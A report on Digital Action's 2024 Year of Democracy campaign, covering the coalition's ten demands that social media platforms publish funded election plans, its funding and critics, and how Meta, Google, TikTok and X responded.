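# Digital Action's 2024 Year of Democracy campaign and its demands on technology companies

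## What was the Year of Democracy campaign, and who ran it?

The Year of Democracy was an international campaign to make the largest social media companies protect voters in every country that held a national election in 2024. Digital Action, a campaign group based in the United States, ran it in the name of the Global Coalition for Tech Justice ("the coalition"), a network of civil society groups and individual experts that Digital Action convenes. In July 2023 the coalition wrote to Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Google (the owner of YouTube), TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). It asked each company to publish and fund election action plans, one global and one for each country voting, that set out how it would protect users and the vote. With the request, the coalition listed ten features that every plan should have ("the ten asks").

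The coalition made this request because, it argued, the companies had concentrated their trust and safety work and spending on the United States and on English, and had neglected the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, whom it calls the global majority. Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff, contractors, rules and tools a platform uses to limit harmful content and abuse. It includes content moderation, in which people or software decide whether a post or advertisement stays up, carries a label, reaches fewer people or comes down.

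### Why 2024

The US presidential election and the European Parliament election both took place in 2024, as did national votes in India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and dozens of other countries. Alexandra Pardal, then Digital Action's campaigns director, made the case for the campaign in October 2023 at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. According to the transcript, IGF's *Town Hall #117 Protect people and elections, not Big Tech!* (2023), Pardal expected more than 2 billion people to be entitled to vote, at a time when generative AI was making manipulation easier and technology companies were laying off staff.

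The overlap with the American and European votes also suited the campaign's tactics. Open Government Partnership's pre-launch post, *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*, describes a theory of change in which "media and elite pressure in the US and EU" leads platforms to invest more elsewhere. On that reasoning, the best time to make demands on behalf of voters in Bangladesh or Ghana was a year when US and EU officials were already watching the platforms.

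Figures for the size of the election year vary, partly because some sources counted elections and others counted countries. The European Parliament election, for example, is one election in 27 countries. At the launch, Wesam Abo Marq's *Global Coalition for Tech Justice Warns* (2023), written for the fact-checking site Misbar, a coalition member, counted "more than 50" elections. The Open Government Partnership post gives 65 "general elections". The coalition's later statements give more than 65 countries, and the programme entry for the October session, IGF's *Protect people and elections, not Big Tech* (2023), gives over 70. Some early lists also relied on calendars that turned out to be wrong. In an article republished by Global Witness, Sherylle Dass (2023) of South Africa's Legal Resources Centre, who sat on the coalition's steering group, gave a total of 65 elections and named Egypt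 and Ethiopia among the countries due to vote. Egypt elected its president in December 2023, and Ethiopia held no general election in 2024.

The campaign's usual figure, over 2 billion voters in some 65 countries, is best read as a rough count of eligible voters. The 2 billion was an estimate of people entitled to vote, though later campaign texts refer to 2 billion people "voting". TIME wrote of more than half the world's population going to the polls, which can only be right if it counts everyone living in the countries holding elections, including children.

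### Digital Action

Liz Carolan founded Digital Action, according to her Foxglove staff profile, *Liz Carolan, Interim Co-Director (Sabbatical Cover)*. She came from a project on online campaigning in Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, according to FuJo's *Liz Carolan*. Digital Action dates its work from 2019, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and is openly critical of this one, says in *Digital Action* that the New Venture Fund formed the group in 2018. Both dates could be right, since the fund may have formally set up the project some months before it had money or staff. Digital Action's funders record their first grants to it in 2019.

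Digital Action is a fiscally sponsored project of the New Venture Fund, not a separate charity. The fund, a non-profit in Washington, sponsors many unrelated projects, and InfluenceWatch adds that Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that works for left-of-centre donors, manages it. The fund lends Digital Action its tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and receives grants on its behalf. Funders' records therefore list those grants under the fund's name, which makes them easy to overstate. MacArthur Foundation's *New Venture Fund* puts that foundation's awards to the fund at $29.47 million between 2011 and 2020, for work that included the US census and nuclear policy as well as Digital Action.

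Digital Action's website lists five funding partners: Luminate, the MacArthur Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Skoll Foundation and the Ford Foundation. InfluenceWatch adds the Wallace Foundation and Unbound Philanthropy. The best evidence for the amounts is the funders' own grant pages, the Ford Foundation's *Core support for Digital Action* and Luminate's *New Venture Fund*. The MacArthur amounts come from a second critical profile, InfluenceWatch's *Global Coalition for Tech Justice*.

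| Funder | Amount | Period | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford | $300,000 | April 2019 to March 2021 | Ford Foundation |
| Ford | $300,000 | April 2021 to May 2023 | Ford Foundation |
| Luminate | $300,000 | 20 months from 2023 | Luminate |
| MacArthur | $250,000 | 2019 | InfluenceWatch |
| MacArthur | $400,000 | two years from 2020 | InfluenceWatch |
| MacArthur | $400,000 | two years from 2022 | InfluenceWatch |
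| MacArthur | $37,000 | 2023 | InfluenceWatch |

The MacArthur Foundation's page confirms a one-year grant to Digital Action in 2019 but gives no amount, so all four MacArthur sums come from InfluenceWatch. The funders' records do not contradict these sums. Luminate's grant, titled "Digital Action 2023/2024 Grant", is the one in the table most clearly tied to the campaign's dates. The second Ford grant ended two months before the coalition first wrote to the companies.

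InfluenceWatch objects more to the coalition's aim than to its funding. It describes the coalition as a group that "promotes censorship and regulation in the name of protecting democracy". The coalition did ask for more moderation, and for regulators to step in where companies failed. But it also asked companies to publish every government request to suppress speech, where the law allows, which would be an unusual demand from a group that favored censorship.

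Pardal led the organisation for much of the campaign, first as campaigns director and by February 2024 as interim co-executive director. The Skoll Foundation's undated profile, *Dalia Othman*, also lists Othman as co-executive director. She is a digital rights advocate who had earlier helped run the research group The Engine Room. Bruna Martins dos Santos managed the global campaign in 2023. Mona Shtaya, campaigns and partnerships manager, also led the group's dealings with companies and spoke for the campaign in 2024.

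Digital Action is still active in late 2026, with staff in Zambia, Palestine, Germany, Spain, the UK and the US. More of its work now concerns AI. It runs an "AI Commons" project, which aims to give more people a say in how AI develops, and has published a survey of national AI strategies in South-West Asia and North Africa. It also campaigns on women's experience online. In October 2026 it published a joint statement against Ecuador's deportation of the software developer Ola Bini.

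### The coalition

The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, listed the coalition as "newly formed" in June 2023, three months before its public launch (*Global Coalition for Tech Justice*, 2023). According to InfluenceWatch, applicants had to support the campaign's demands and accept a code of conduct. They also chose a way to help, such as supplying data, lobbying governments or investigating stories for the press.

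The members range from international organisations to very small local ones. The public list includes Human Rights Watch, Global Witness, Avaaz and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, as well as Paradigm Initiative and the Legal Resources Centre in Africa, Conectas in Brazil, TEDIC in Paraguay, 7amleh and SMEX in the Middle East, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and the Myanmar Internet Project. Members also include fact-checkers, newsrooms and a few groups that specialise in advertising, such as Check My Ads and the Conscious Ad Network.

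Global Coalition for Tech Justice's *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign* lists the coalition's members but leaves out some names "for security or other reasons", which it does not specify. One of the campaign's own cases may illustrate the security concerns. In the webinar slides for Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and Distrust* (2024), the Tunisian activist Rania Amdouni recounts how the government and others published her personal details on social media, and how she then received threats at home.

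Published figures for the coalition's size appear inconsistent. Dass wrote of 149 partners in September 2023. A month later, in a single session at the Internet Governance Forum, Martins dos Santos spoke of "over 100" organisations and individuals and Pardal of "over 160" organisations. An early 2024 article in IPS Journal gave a figure of over 150 organisations, while Digital Action was by then telling investors that it had "over 200 member organisations and experts in over 55 countries". TEDIC's *We Ask Big Tech to protect people and elections* gave a lower figure of "over 170".

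The figures vary mostly because some include individuals and others don't. The public list of 5 April 2024 has about 150 organisations and about 50 individuals, so "over 200" matches the combined total. The figure of 170 probably comes from the June 2024 appeal to advertisers, where Global Coalition for Tech Justice (2024) listed 173 organisations and 52 individuals. Paradigm Initiative, the India American Muslim Council, the Disarm Foundation and Dukingire Isi Yacu each appear twice on that list, three more groups recur under variant names, and three entries counted as organisations are people. Without these, about 163 organisations remain. The list also shows only who signed one statement, which may not match the membership. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation appears only on the June list, and the National Democratic Institute only on the April one. Business Post's *Meta, Google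 and TikTok accused of failing to protect elections from interference* credited the coalition with experts from 140 countries, which looks like a mistake because it is more than double any number the coalition has claimed.

### From the companies to the people who fund them

The campaign approached the companies in July 2023 to get plans in place before voting began. Abo Marq reported that by late September the companies had neither responded nor shared any plans. Pardal later said, more mildly, that none had "responded adequately".

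The campaign launched publicly on 15 September 2023, the International Day of Democracy, to attract press coverage and allies. According to the Open Government Partnership post, it hoped to use the influence of civil society, electoral commissions, legislators, activists and journalists. The October session at the Internet Governance Forum was meant to introduce the campaign to internet policy specialists and collect ideas from groups in the global majority. Some speakers departed from the campaign's message. Ashnah Kalemera, of the African policy group CIPESA, began with how technology helps elections, from voter registration to counting results, and listed government network shutdowns among the threats. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor in Brazil, doubted that content moderation was significantly shaping elections there, or at least that anyone could show it, because the platforms released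 only generic totals of what they had removed.

In early 2024 the campaign turned to investors. Digital Action presented its case on 13 February at a webinar of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network of shareholders. In a March article, *Securing Big Tech Disclosures in 2024's Year of Democracy*, Pardal (2024) urged shareholders to ask the companies for information they had not given campaigners: risk assessments for each market, trust and safety spending by country, and the number of moderators for each language. Part of the argument was that shareholders could question a company wherever it operated, while in large parts of the world no regulator could compel an answer. The European Union was an exception, because its Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections. Pardal also argued that harmful content was a commercial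 risk because it damaged the advertisers who appeared beside it.

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights took this up and invited its members into joint talks with the companies, according to its *Technology, Democracy and Elections*. Shareholders may have had limited influence, because X and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, were privately held, and the founders of Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, controlled most of the votes at their companies.

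In April 2024 the coalition approached the companies again, this time publicly, with a joint letter signed by at least 160 groups in 55 countries. It gave the letter to TIME the week India began voting. Shtaya told the magazine that the companies took stricter measures in the United States because they were "legally and politically accountable" there. A week earlier, more than 200 organisations, researchers and journalists had sent a dozen platforms a separate letter organised by the American media-policy group Free Press. The two letters are easy to confuse because many groups signed both.

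On 14 June 2024 the coalition appealed to advertisers, whose spending the technology companies depended on. It wrote that its pleas to the companies had "fallen on deaf ears". It asked brands to sign a solidarity letter and to call publicly for protection in the elections still to come, including those in Tunisia, Ghana and the United States. To show that brands could lose sales, the coalition cited an advertising-industry survey in which almost 90% of British consumers said they would buy less from a company whose advertisements ran beside racist or hateful content, though what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they actually buy.

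The 2023 list of hoped-for allies included no investors or advertisers, but by the February webinar Digital Action's slides listed both as part of the plan, four months before the coalition wrote to any brand. Frustration therefore better explains when the coalition turned to investors and advertisers than where the idea came from.

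## What exactly did the campaign ask the companies to do?

The Global Coalition for Tech Justice calls its ten asks for election action plans "specific, measurable demands", and some are. Anyone could check whether a company had published how many Hindi-speaking moderators it has. But a request to "strengthen" work with fact-checkers has no baseline or target, so a company's claim to have met it would be hard to disprove.

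The campaign's ten demands were public by September 2023, when Abo Marq summarised them, and the version the coalition used in April 2024 was the same in substance.

### The ten asks

Under ask 1, a company would check its rules and enforcement against international human rights and electoral standards. It would also work with election bodies, free of political interference, and help independent election monitors. The coalition did not ask companies to publish the results of the check, so outsiders would see little of it. Ask 2 is easier to verify. It calls for human rights impact assessments, which examine how a company's products and policies affect people's rights. Outside experts would carry one out wherever none existed, and the company would publish the findings quickly and respond to them. Readers could confirm that an assessment had appeared and who wrote it, but not whether it had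 changed any decision.

Ask 3, on money and staff, is the most quantitative of the asks. The coalition wanted each company to publish, for each country, what it spent on trust and safety and how many employees and contractors it had for each language and dialect, and to justify those choices. Companies would use a standard format so that researchers and regulators could follow what they did. Meta states that its review teams work in over 50 languages at more than 20 sites, but the coalition wanted to know how many people worked in each language. Outsiders could easily confirm that a company had published such figures, but not that the figures were right. The independent audits in ask 9 cover how companies enforce their rules, not what they spend.

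**Tools and timing.** Ask 4 is for companies to offer every country their full range of protective tools, including those already tested in the United States, and to list which tools they used where and explain any differences. A company could therefore withhold a tool if it explained why. Outsiders could check only part of the list, because users can see some tools, such as labels on posts, but not changes in how software ranks posts. Ask 5 is for companies to keep protections running from the months before a vote until the whole electoral process ends. The coalition wrote that companies had made post-election violence easier in the past by withdrawing measures too early. It did not ask for start and end dates, which outsiders would need to check whether a company had kept its protections running.

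**Local partners.** Ask 6 calls for local staff and larger moderation teams who know the language and culture, to make up for software that works poorly outside English. The coalition also suggested that platforms meet civil society groups jointly, so that separate conversations don't lead to different standards. Ask 7 calls for more partnerships with fact-checkers, independent media and civil society, and for funding to support them. Companies would report the amount of "meaningful engagement", a term the coalition left undefined, though partners could dispute a company's account of its work with them. The fact-checkers and newsrooms in the coalition stood to gain from this ask.

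**Independence from governments.** In ask 8, the campaign asked companies to publish all their contacts with governments, every government request to suppress speech and every surveillance demand, where the law allows. It also asked them to end exemptions that let politicians break company rules in ways that undermine an election or violate citizens' rights, and to have political advertisements fact-checked. An outsider could look for the exemptions in a company's published rules. The list of government contacts would be much harder to check, because often only the company and the government would know what was missing.

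**Transparency and accountability.** Ask 9 covers:

- data access and training for researchers, journalists, civil society and election monitors;
- investment in CrowdTangle, the tool for tracking what spreads on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta instead closed in August 2024;
- similar tools at Google's parent, Alphabet, and free or affordable access to X's data feed for outside software;
- complete and accurate ad libraries (public archives of political advertisements), including how advertisers targeted people and what they spent;
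- independent audits of enforcement, of errors in the ad libraries and of how algorithms affect harm;
- published moderation rules, with details of how users learn of a decision and appeal against it.

To show why ad libraries matter, Pardal wrote that YouTube's lack of transparency about political ad spending during Pakistan's 2024 election prevented scrutiny of possible breaches of campaign finance law. Researchers would know at once whether they had access to data, and they could use the data to test many of a company's other claims. Ask 10 is to let people document and archive harms on the platforms, along with evidence of whether the company's countermeasures worked. Without an archive, a post is lost as evidence once the company deletes it.

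### Spending by risk, not market size

The demands are based on the principle that companies should invest in trust and safety in proportion to risk, not market size. The coalition meant this principle to correct what it saw as neglect of the global majority.

An invented example shows what the principle would change. A company has $100 million to spend on trust and safety in two countries. Country A has 30 million users and brings in $900 million a year. Country B has 60 million users, brings in $100 million a year and has a recent history of election violence. The company scores the risk at 2 in A and 3 in B.

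| How the company divides the money (invented figures) | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By revenue | $90 million | $10 million |
| By risk score | $40 million | $60 million |
| By risk score multiplied by users | $25 million | $75 million |

Both risk-based splits fit the principle, but they differ by $15 million for each country. The coalition gave no formula for measuring risk, so each company could choose its own.

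The coalition also set no minimum for spending. If the company cut its total budget to $10 million and divided it by risk score, Country B would get $6 million. That is less than it got under the revenue split, even though the spending would be in proportion to risk. The coalition wanted "fully resourced" plans but gave no figure. The main safeguard is the demand that companies justify their choices in public, which would let others challenge the scores.

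Free-expression specialists have endorsed the same principle. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group whose Eastern Africa office signed the asks, argued in *How can online platforms support the democratic process without censorship* (2024) that platforms should allocate resources according to human rights risks, not a country's profit potential or its government's political power. In *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, Khan (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, urged platforms to provide enough staff and expertise everywhere, whatever their commercial or political interests. Many of her other recommendations resemble the asks, including impact assessments before elections and publication of government takedown requests. Her report cites several Digital Action briefings, so her agreement is not wholly independent. Neither she nor ARTICLE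 19 offered a formula for measuring risk.

### Does the list invite censorship?

InfluenceWatch describes the coalition's goal as a movement to "legally force big tech corporations to censor users on their platforms". The coalition did want legal force where companies failed, but the charge of censorship fits its asks less well. It did not ask companies to remove any particular opinion, and it wanted every plan to protect free expression. Free-expression groups also supported the campaign. Besides ARTICLE 19's Eastern Africa office, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, signed the June 2024 appeal to advertisers, which repeated the call for election plans.

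Some of the coalition's wording supports the critics. It wanted an online environment "free of misinformation, hate speech, and manipulation" and defined none of those terms. Taken literally, this would mean removing every false statement about an election. International law sets a narrower standard for governments, which Khan explains may not restrict harmless speech just because it is false. Fact-checking political advertisements and ending politicians' exemptions would also mean more moderation of political speech, which ARTICLE 19 says deserves the most protection.

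Free-expression advocates have also cautioned, though not in criticism of this campaign, that repressive governments can use "misinformation" as a reason to silence opponents. ARTICLE 19 warned that governments press platforms to remove content at election time, sometimes on the pretext of fighting disinformation, and that ruling parties control some electoral authorities. According to Khan, the Indian government reportedly ordered Facebook, X and Instagram to block hundreds of activists' accounts before the 2024 election. In July 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution by consensus that urged governments to respect free expression when they counter disinformation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*.

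Election bodies can themselves censor. At the October 2023 IGF session, Lia Hernández of IPANDETEC, a digital rights group in Panama and a coalition member, said that Panama's electoral tribunal had fined journalists and ordered them to take down information about Ricardo Martinelli, a former president who was running again.

In asks 1 and 8, the coalition asked companies to deal with election bodies free of political interference and to publish what governments ask of them. This only partly addresses government pressure, because a government that censors can also make it illegal to disclose its requests, and the coalition asked for disclosure only where the law permits it. A company could also publish a request and still comply with it. Both ARTICLE 19 and Khan want companies to use legal means to resist demands that violate free expression or, failing that, to apply them as narrowly as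 possible. ARTICLE 19 would also rule out agreements that let electoral authorities flag posts for restriction without a court order. The ten asks include none of these measures. The shorter list that Open Government Partnership published before the launch had only five asks and left out the one on government pressure.

A government may slow down or block a platform that disobeys it. Moderation can provoke the same response. Ashnah Kalemera of CIPESA told the IGF session that Uganda had shut off Facebook after the platform removed many accounts there during an election, for reasons that were not very clear. The block was still in place in early 2025, according to Khan. ARTICLE 19 wanted platforms to prepare for shutdowns with tools that keep users connected, a subject the ten asks do not cover.

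### Could disclosure do harm?

Some of the doubts about disclosure came from inside the coalition. Daniel Arnaudo of the National Democratic Institute, a US non-profit that supports democratic institutions abroad, told the IGF session that openness about algorithms could be good, but warned that people with a perfect understanding of an algorithm could game it. The campaign's demands avoid the worst of this risk because they call for audits of what algorithms do, not publication of the code.

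Arnaudo also warned that employees in authoritarian countries could become "bargaining chips" for governments. The coalition's call for local staff carries this risk, and its asks include no safeguards for those employees. Companies can reduce the risk by hiring people who speak the language but live elsewhere. Meta, for example, says it may send a Tagalog post to a reviewer outside the Philippines. But staff abroad may know less about local politics, and the coalition wanted local teams partly for that knowledge.

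Yasmin Curzi told the same session that the journalist Patrícia Campos Mello had asked Facebook and YouTube how much they were investing in content moderation in Brazil. The companies declined to answer, calling the information "sensitive data". Curzi replied that the question concerned only aggregate figures. A national total seems unlikely to help anyone evade moderation, though it might embarrass a company or interest its competitors.

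### Regulators as the fallback

The coalition wanted regulators in democratic countries to step in if companies failed to protect elections. It wanted regulators where a company had its headquarters to take the lead if a country's government was oppressive or was weakening democracy.

For Meta, Google and X, the home government is the United States, where regulators have little power over content moderation. Calabrese and Müller, in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, explain that the Supreme Court treats moderation as expression protected by the First Amendment. A US agency would therefore face serious constitutional obstacles if it tried to order a platform to moderate in a particular way. Many state measures on moderation, including some on disclosure, have failed in legislatures or in court. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and the coalition did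 not explain how its fallback would work when the home government was authoritarian.

The European Union came closest to what the coalition wanted. In 2023, Digital Action and 55 other groups asked the European Commission to use the Digital Services Act to make companies publish election plans, according to People vs Big Tech's *Safeguarding Europe's 2024 Elections*. They also wanted product changes, such as recommendation systems that spread less disinformation and an end to the use of observed or inferred personal data to target political advertisements, whereas the ten asks include little on product design.

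The Act requires services with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce election risks while protecting fundamental rights, including free expression. This is close to the coalition's idea of acting according to risk, and the Act goes beyond the asks because it is enforceable through fines. It also requires these services to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, which weakens the argument that such numbers must stay secret elsewhere. But it does not require an election plan before each vote or trust and safety spending figures for each country, and it does not protect voters outside the EU.

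The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that companies review their election measures after a vote and publish a non-confidential version of the review for public comment, according to EUbusiness.

Enforcement has been uneven. Calabrese and Müller concluded that the rules did not yet deter companies enough. In December 2024 Romania's courts annulled a presidential election over concerns about foreign manipulation through TikTok, and the Commission opened proceedings against the company. Before the rerun in May 2025, while the investigation was still open, TikTok hired Romanian-language experts and improved its detection and labelling of political accounts, according to Khan. The coalition had asked for these kinds of steps, and TikTok took them under pressure from a regulator.

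The 2024 guidelines were still in use in March 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron urged the Commission to update them. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* that he wanted stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a stronger role for member states.

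## How did Meta, Google, TikTok and X respond?

The coalition says none of the four companies gave it the plans it wanted. Meta, Google and TikTok published posts about particular elections, and the dispute is largely over whether those posts counted as plans.

The coalition's description of the response changed over time. According to Abo Marq, the companies had not replied at all by September 2023, while Pardal's account was that they had not replied adequately by March 2024. In April Mona Shtaya of Digital Action told TIME that the companies had largely ignored the requests, and in June the Global Coalition for Tech Justice called their response "totally inadequate".

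These statements can all be true. Most likely, the companies sent nothing in the first two months, then had some contact with the campaign and published posts that the coalition did not accept as plans. Shtaya acknowledged the posts but said they were often vague and lacked details such as the number of moderators for each country, language and dialect. The coalition did not quote any company's reply in its statements, so outsiders cannot judge how far short the replies fell.

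### What each company told TIME

TIME asked all four companies for comment in April 2024, when it reported on the coalition's joint letter.

**Meta** replied that it had provided "extensive public information about our preparations for elections in major countries", and cited its statements on India, the EU, Brazil and South Africa. The coalition had asked for a plan for every country voting, not only major ones. Some of Meta's promises were specific, however. In its India plan, Meta (2024) said it had 12 fact-checking partners working in 16 Indian languages and English, its largest such network in any country, and content reviewers covering 20 Indian languages. On the advice of local partners, it also promised to remove false claims that a person of one religion had physically harmed someone of another. India's Election Commission could flag unlawful posts to Meta through a priority channel,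 under a voluntary code that Meta had joined in 2019.

**Google** pointed to its statements on the United States, India and Europe. Google's *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) described a team of local experts working around the clock "across all major Indian languages", but did not give the team's size. Google required election advertisers to verify their identity and, where necessary, to show a certificate from the Election Commission. It offered voting information on Search in English and Hindi, and had begun to restrict the election questions its AI chatbot, Gemini, would answer.

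**TikTok** had the longest list of statements: a general one and separate posts on Indonesia, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan, the European Parliament, the United States and the United Kingdom. It promised an in-app election centre for Pakistan in English and Urdu, according to The Friday Times' *TikTok launches integrity measures ahead of general elections 2024*. TikTok later said that local community organisations were helping it identify possible misinformation, Dawn reported.

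**X** did not respond to the magazine.

### Did the posts cover only the American vote?

In her March article, Pardal wrote that Meta had made a single reference to one new global policy, and that Google, YouTube and TikTok's posts on the 2024 elections "solely talked about" the US presidential race.

TikTok's election commitments extended beyond the United States. Its general statement, *Protecting election integrity in 2024* (Loftus, 2024), came from the head of trust and safety at its US arm, and most of the specific promises concerned American voters. But the statement also described work with 17 fact-checking organisations in over 50 languages, and election centres that had reached more than 55 million people worldwide the year before. Five days later, TikTok announced its measures for Pakistan (Arab News, *TikTok announces measures to combat misinformation, hate speech ahead of Pakistan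 elections*, 2024).

The charge against Google is harder to settle. Google published its India post on 12 March, so Pardal may have written her article before it appeared. Shtaya's version in April, that some companies seemed to focus disproportionately on the United States, was more careful and fits the evidence better. The dates of the posts give it some support:

| Post | Published | Voting began | Notice |
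| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok on the United States | 18 January 2024 | 5 November 2024 | 292 days |
| TikTok on the United Kingdom | 28 March 2024 | 4 July 2024 | 98 days |
| Google on India | 12 March 2024 | 19 April 2024 | 38 days |
| TikTok on Pakistan | 23 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 16 days |

TikTok published *Our work to prepare for the UK 2024 elections* (2024) before the prime minister had called the general election, though local elections were due in May. The time between an announcement and a vote is only a rough guide to priorities, because American law fixes the date of the presidential election years ahead and a company can start work long before it announces anything. Still, the coalition had asked for protection that began months before each vote, and a Pakistani voter who relied on TikTok's announcements would have heard about it 16 days before the election.

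### One plan marked against the ten asks

Meta's post *How Meta Is Preparing for the 2024 South African Elections* is a fair test of what the companies were offering, because it is detailed and concerns a country the coalition often cited. Idé Siddo (2024), Meta's public policy director for sub-Saharan Africa, set out the measures in April, before the vote on 29 May. The plan does well on one of the ten asks, partly meets six and misses three.

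| Ask | Mark | What Meta published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Rights and electoral standards | Partly met | Cooperation agreement with the Electoral Commission; no check of its rules against human rights standards |
| 2. Human rights impact assessment | Missing | Nothing |
| 3. Spending and staff by country and language | Missing | Global totals only |
| 4. Full range of tools, with differences explained | Partly met | A list of tools for South Africa; no comparison with other countries |
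| 5. Protection through the whole process | Partly met | Measures up to and on election day; nothing about the period afterwards |
| 6. Local staff and language skills | Partly met | Some South African staff in the operations centre; no numbers |
| 7. Partnerships | Largely met | Named fact-checkers and civil society partners; no funding amounts |
| 8. Independence from governments | Partly met | Some official contacts; nothing on takedown requests or politicians' exemptions |
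| 9. Transparency and oversight | Partly met | Public content rules and a research tool for fact-checkers; no independent audits |
| 10. Archive of harms | Missing | Nothing |

A stricter marker could give ask 7 a lower mark, since the coalition also wanted companies to use a standard format to report on their engagement with partners. Asks 8 and 9 only just earn their marks. In Meta's favour, it publishes more about elections than fits in one post, and Idé Siddo directed readers to a general page on the subject.

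The gap on ask 3 matters most because the coalition's complaint centred on spending and staffing. Meta said that it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security worldwide, had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016, and employed 15,000 reviewers covering more than 70 languages. These totals don't show how many reviewers worked in each language. An even split would be roughly 210 per language, but Meta could have had thousands for English and five for Sotho. Idé Siddo named South African languages, including Zulu, Sotho and Setswana, but as languages in which Meta's outside fact-checkers could work. Fact-checkers rate whether claims are accurate, while reviewers decide whether posts break the rules on hate speech or incitement.

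Timing was also a weakness. Meta planned to run messages against hate speech and misinformation on its platforms and local radio for six weeks from 8 April, so they would have ended about ten days before the vote.

Outside evidence indicates that Meta carried out at least part of the plan. DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024) reports that the company worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check and activated its operations centre, though this does not show how well it did either.

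### The replies to Free Press

The companies gave their fullest written answers to a different campaign, the one behind the Free Press letter of 9 April 2024. The letter's signatories made six demands and asked 12 platforms to accept or reject them by 22 April. Free Press then published most of the replies and graded them.

Eight of the 12 platforms replied, but in only six letters, because Google also answered for YouTube and Meta for Instagram. None accepted all six demands, according to Free Press' *Civil-Society Leaders Assess Big Tech Election-Integrity Efforts in Momentous Election Year* (2024). Benavidez and González (2024) added in *Democracy Deferred*, the group's full analysis, that no company gave a timetable or a direct yes or no. Most of the letters were barely two pages long.

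Free Press (2024) did not rate any company's reply "adequate". It rated the replies from TikTok, Reddit and Snap "partial" and those from Google, YouTube, Meta and Pinterest "insufficient". X, Discord, Rumble and Twitch failed. X confirmed receiving the letter but sent nothing more.

TikTok gave the most figures. It planned to spend $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024, had 40,000 people working on it and moderated content in 50 languages. Benavidez and González pointed out that it did not name the languages or give earlier years' figures for comparison. Like Meta's totals, TikTok's figures were not broken down by country. Free Press gave conflicting accounts of whether TikTok had promised to hire more human reviewers. It announced on 23 April that TikTok alone had committed to doing so, but two days later Benavidez and González wrote that the company "did not specifically promise to staff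 up".

Google said it could enforce its policies in English, Spanish, the languages of EU member states and the major Indian languages. It did not say whether it moderated in other Asian languages or in African ones. This omission is probably the most useful evidence in the letters for the coalition's case, although it does not prove that Google had no moderators for those languages.

Meta said it worked with nearly 100 fact-checking organisations in more than 60 languages, but did not commit to more staff. It also planned to block new political advertisements in the last week of the US campaign. Idé Siddo's plan for South Africa contains no such measure, and ask 4 was for companies to explain such differences. Benavidez and González wrote that the block had earlier kept small non-profits from promoting their get-out-the-vote messages, so it is not clearly a benefit.

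The grades don't measure how well companies met the ten asks. Free Press wanted, among other things, moderation of false claims about the 2020 US election, a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements and equal rules for prominent accounts. The coalition was mainly concerned with how companies divided their protection between countries. A platform could probably have met most of the demands in the Free Press letter without publishing staffing figures for any country.

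### The Munich accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and other technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, meaning fake audio, video and images intended to mislead voters. The signatories, who eventually numbered 27, made eight commitments, including to detect and label such content, assess their own AI models for election risks, work with civil society and tell the public what they were doing.

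The accord overlapped with the coalition's demands on openness and work with civil society, but it dealt only with AI. It did not require companies to spend more in neglected countries or to publish staffing figures by language. Pardal saw the accord as a sign that the companies were reactive, since deepfakes had been a known threat for years.

A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, compared the commitments with what the companies had reported. It used their answers to US Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website and their replies to its own questions. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85% of signatories gave Warner some information, but fewer than half posted an update or answered the institute. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of their commitments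 in each round of reporting.

Google and TikTok were among six signatories that reported in all three rounds, and the institute praised Google's answer to Warner for its detail, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. But Google's emailed reply to the institute was mostly about a separate set of White House commitments, and on the Munich accord it mainly referred to an update already on the website. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what those teams did.

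The Brennan Center took the companies' claims as given, so its ratings measure how fully they reported, not how well they protected voters. It blamed much of the problem on the accord's design, because the signatories had not agreed on common measures of progress or given outsiders a way to audit their claims. The previous July, the coalition had asked for standard reporting and independent audits.

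### Can any of these steps be traced to the campaign?

The clearest company response to the campaign came in comments that Meta, Google and TikTok gave TIME, which sought them because of the coalition's letter. The companies' safeguards are much harder to credit to the campaign. Neither Meta nor Google mentioned the coalition in its India plan, and Idé Siddo did not mention it in the South African plan.

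Most of the steps also have another likely origin. South Africa's Electoral Commission had already worked with platforms in two general elections before it signed a cooperation framework with Google, Meta and TikTok, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Electoral Commission partners with social media giants to combat disinformation*. Google cited that framework in its South African plan. The fourth partner was Media Monitoring Africa, a non-profit that belongs to the coalition, so a coalition member did help to shape what companies did in one country. But the commission's earlier work with platforms explains the agreement better than a global letter-writing campaign does.

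The campaign's influence would be easier to show if a company had taken a step that few besides the campaign had requested, such as publishing the number of moderators for each African language. Meta gave no such figure for South Africa. Outsiders also cannot test the campaign's theory that pressure in the United States and Europe would raise spending elsewhere, because they lack the country-by-country figures the coalition requested.

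### After the 2024 elections

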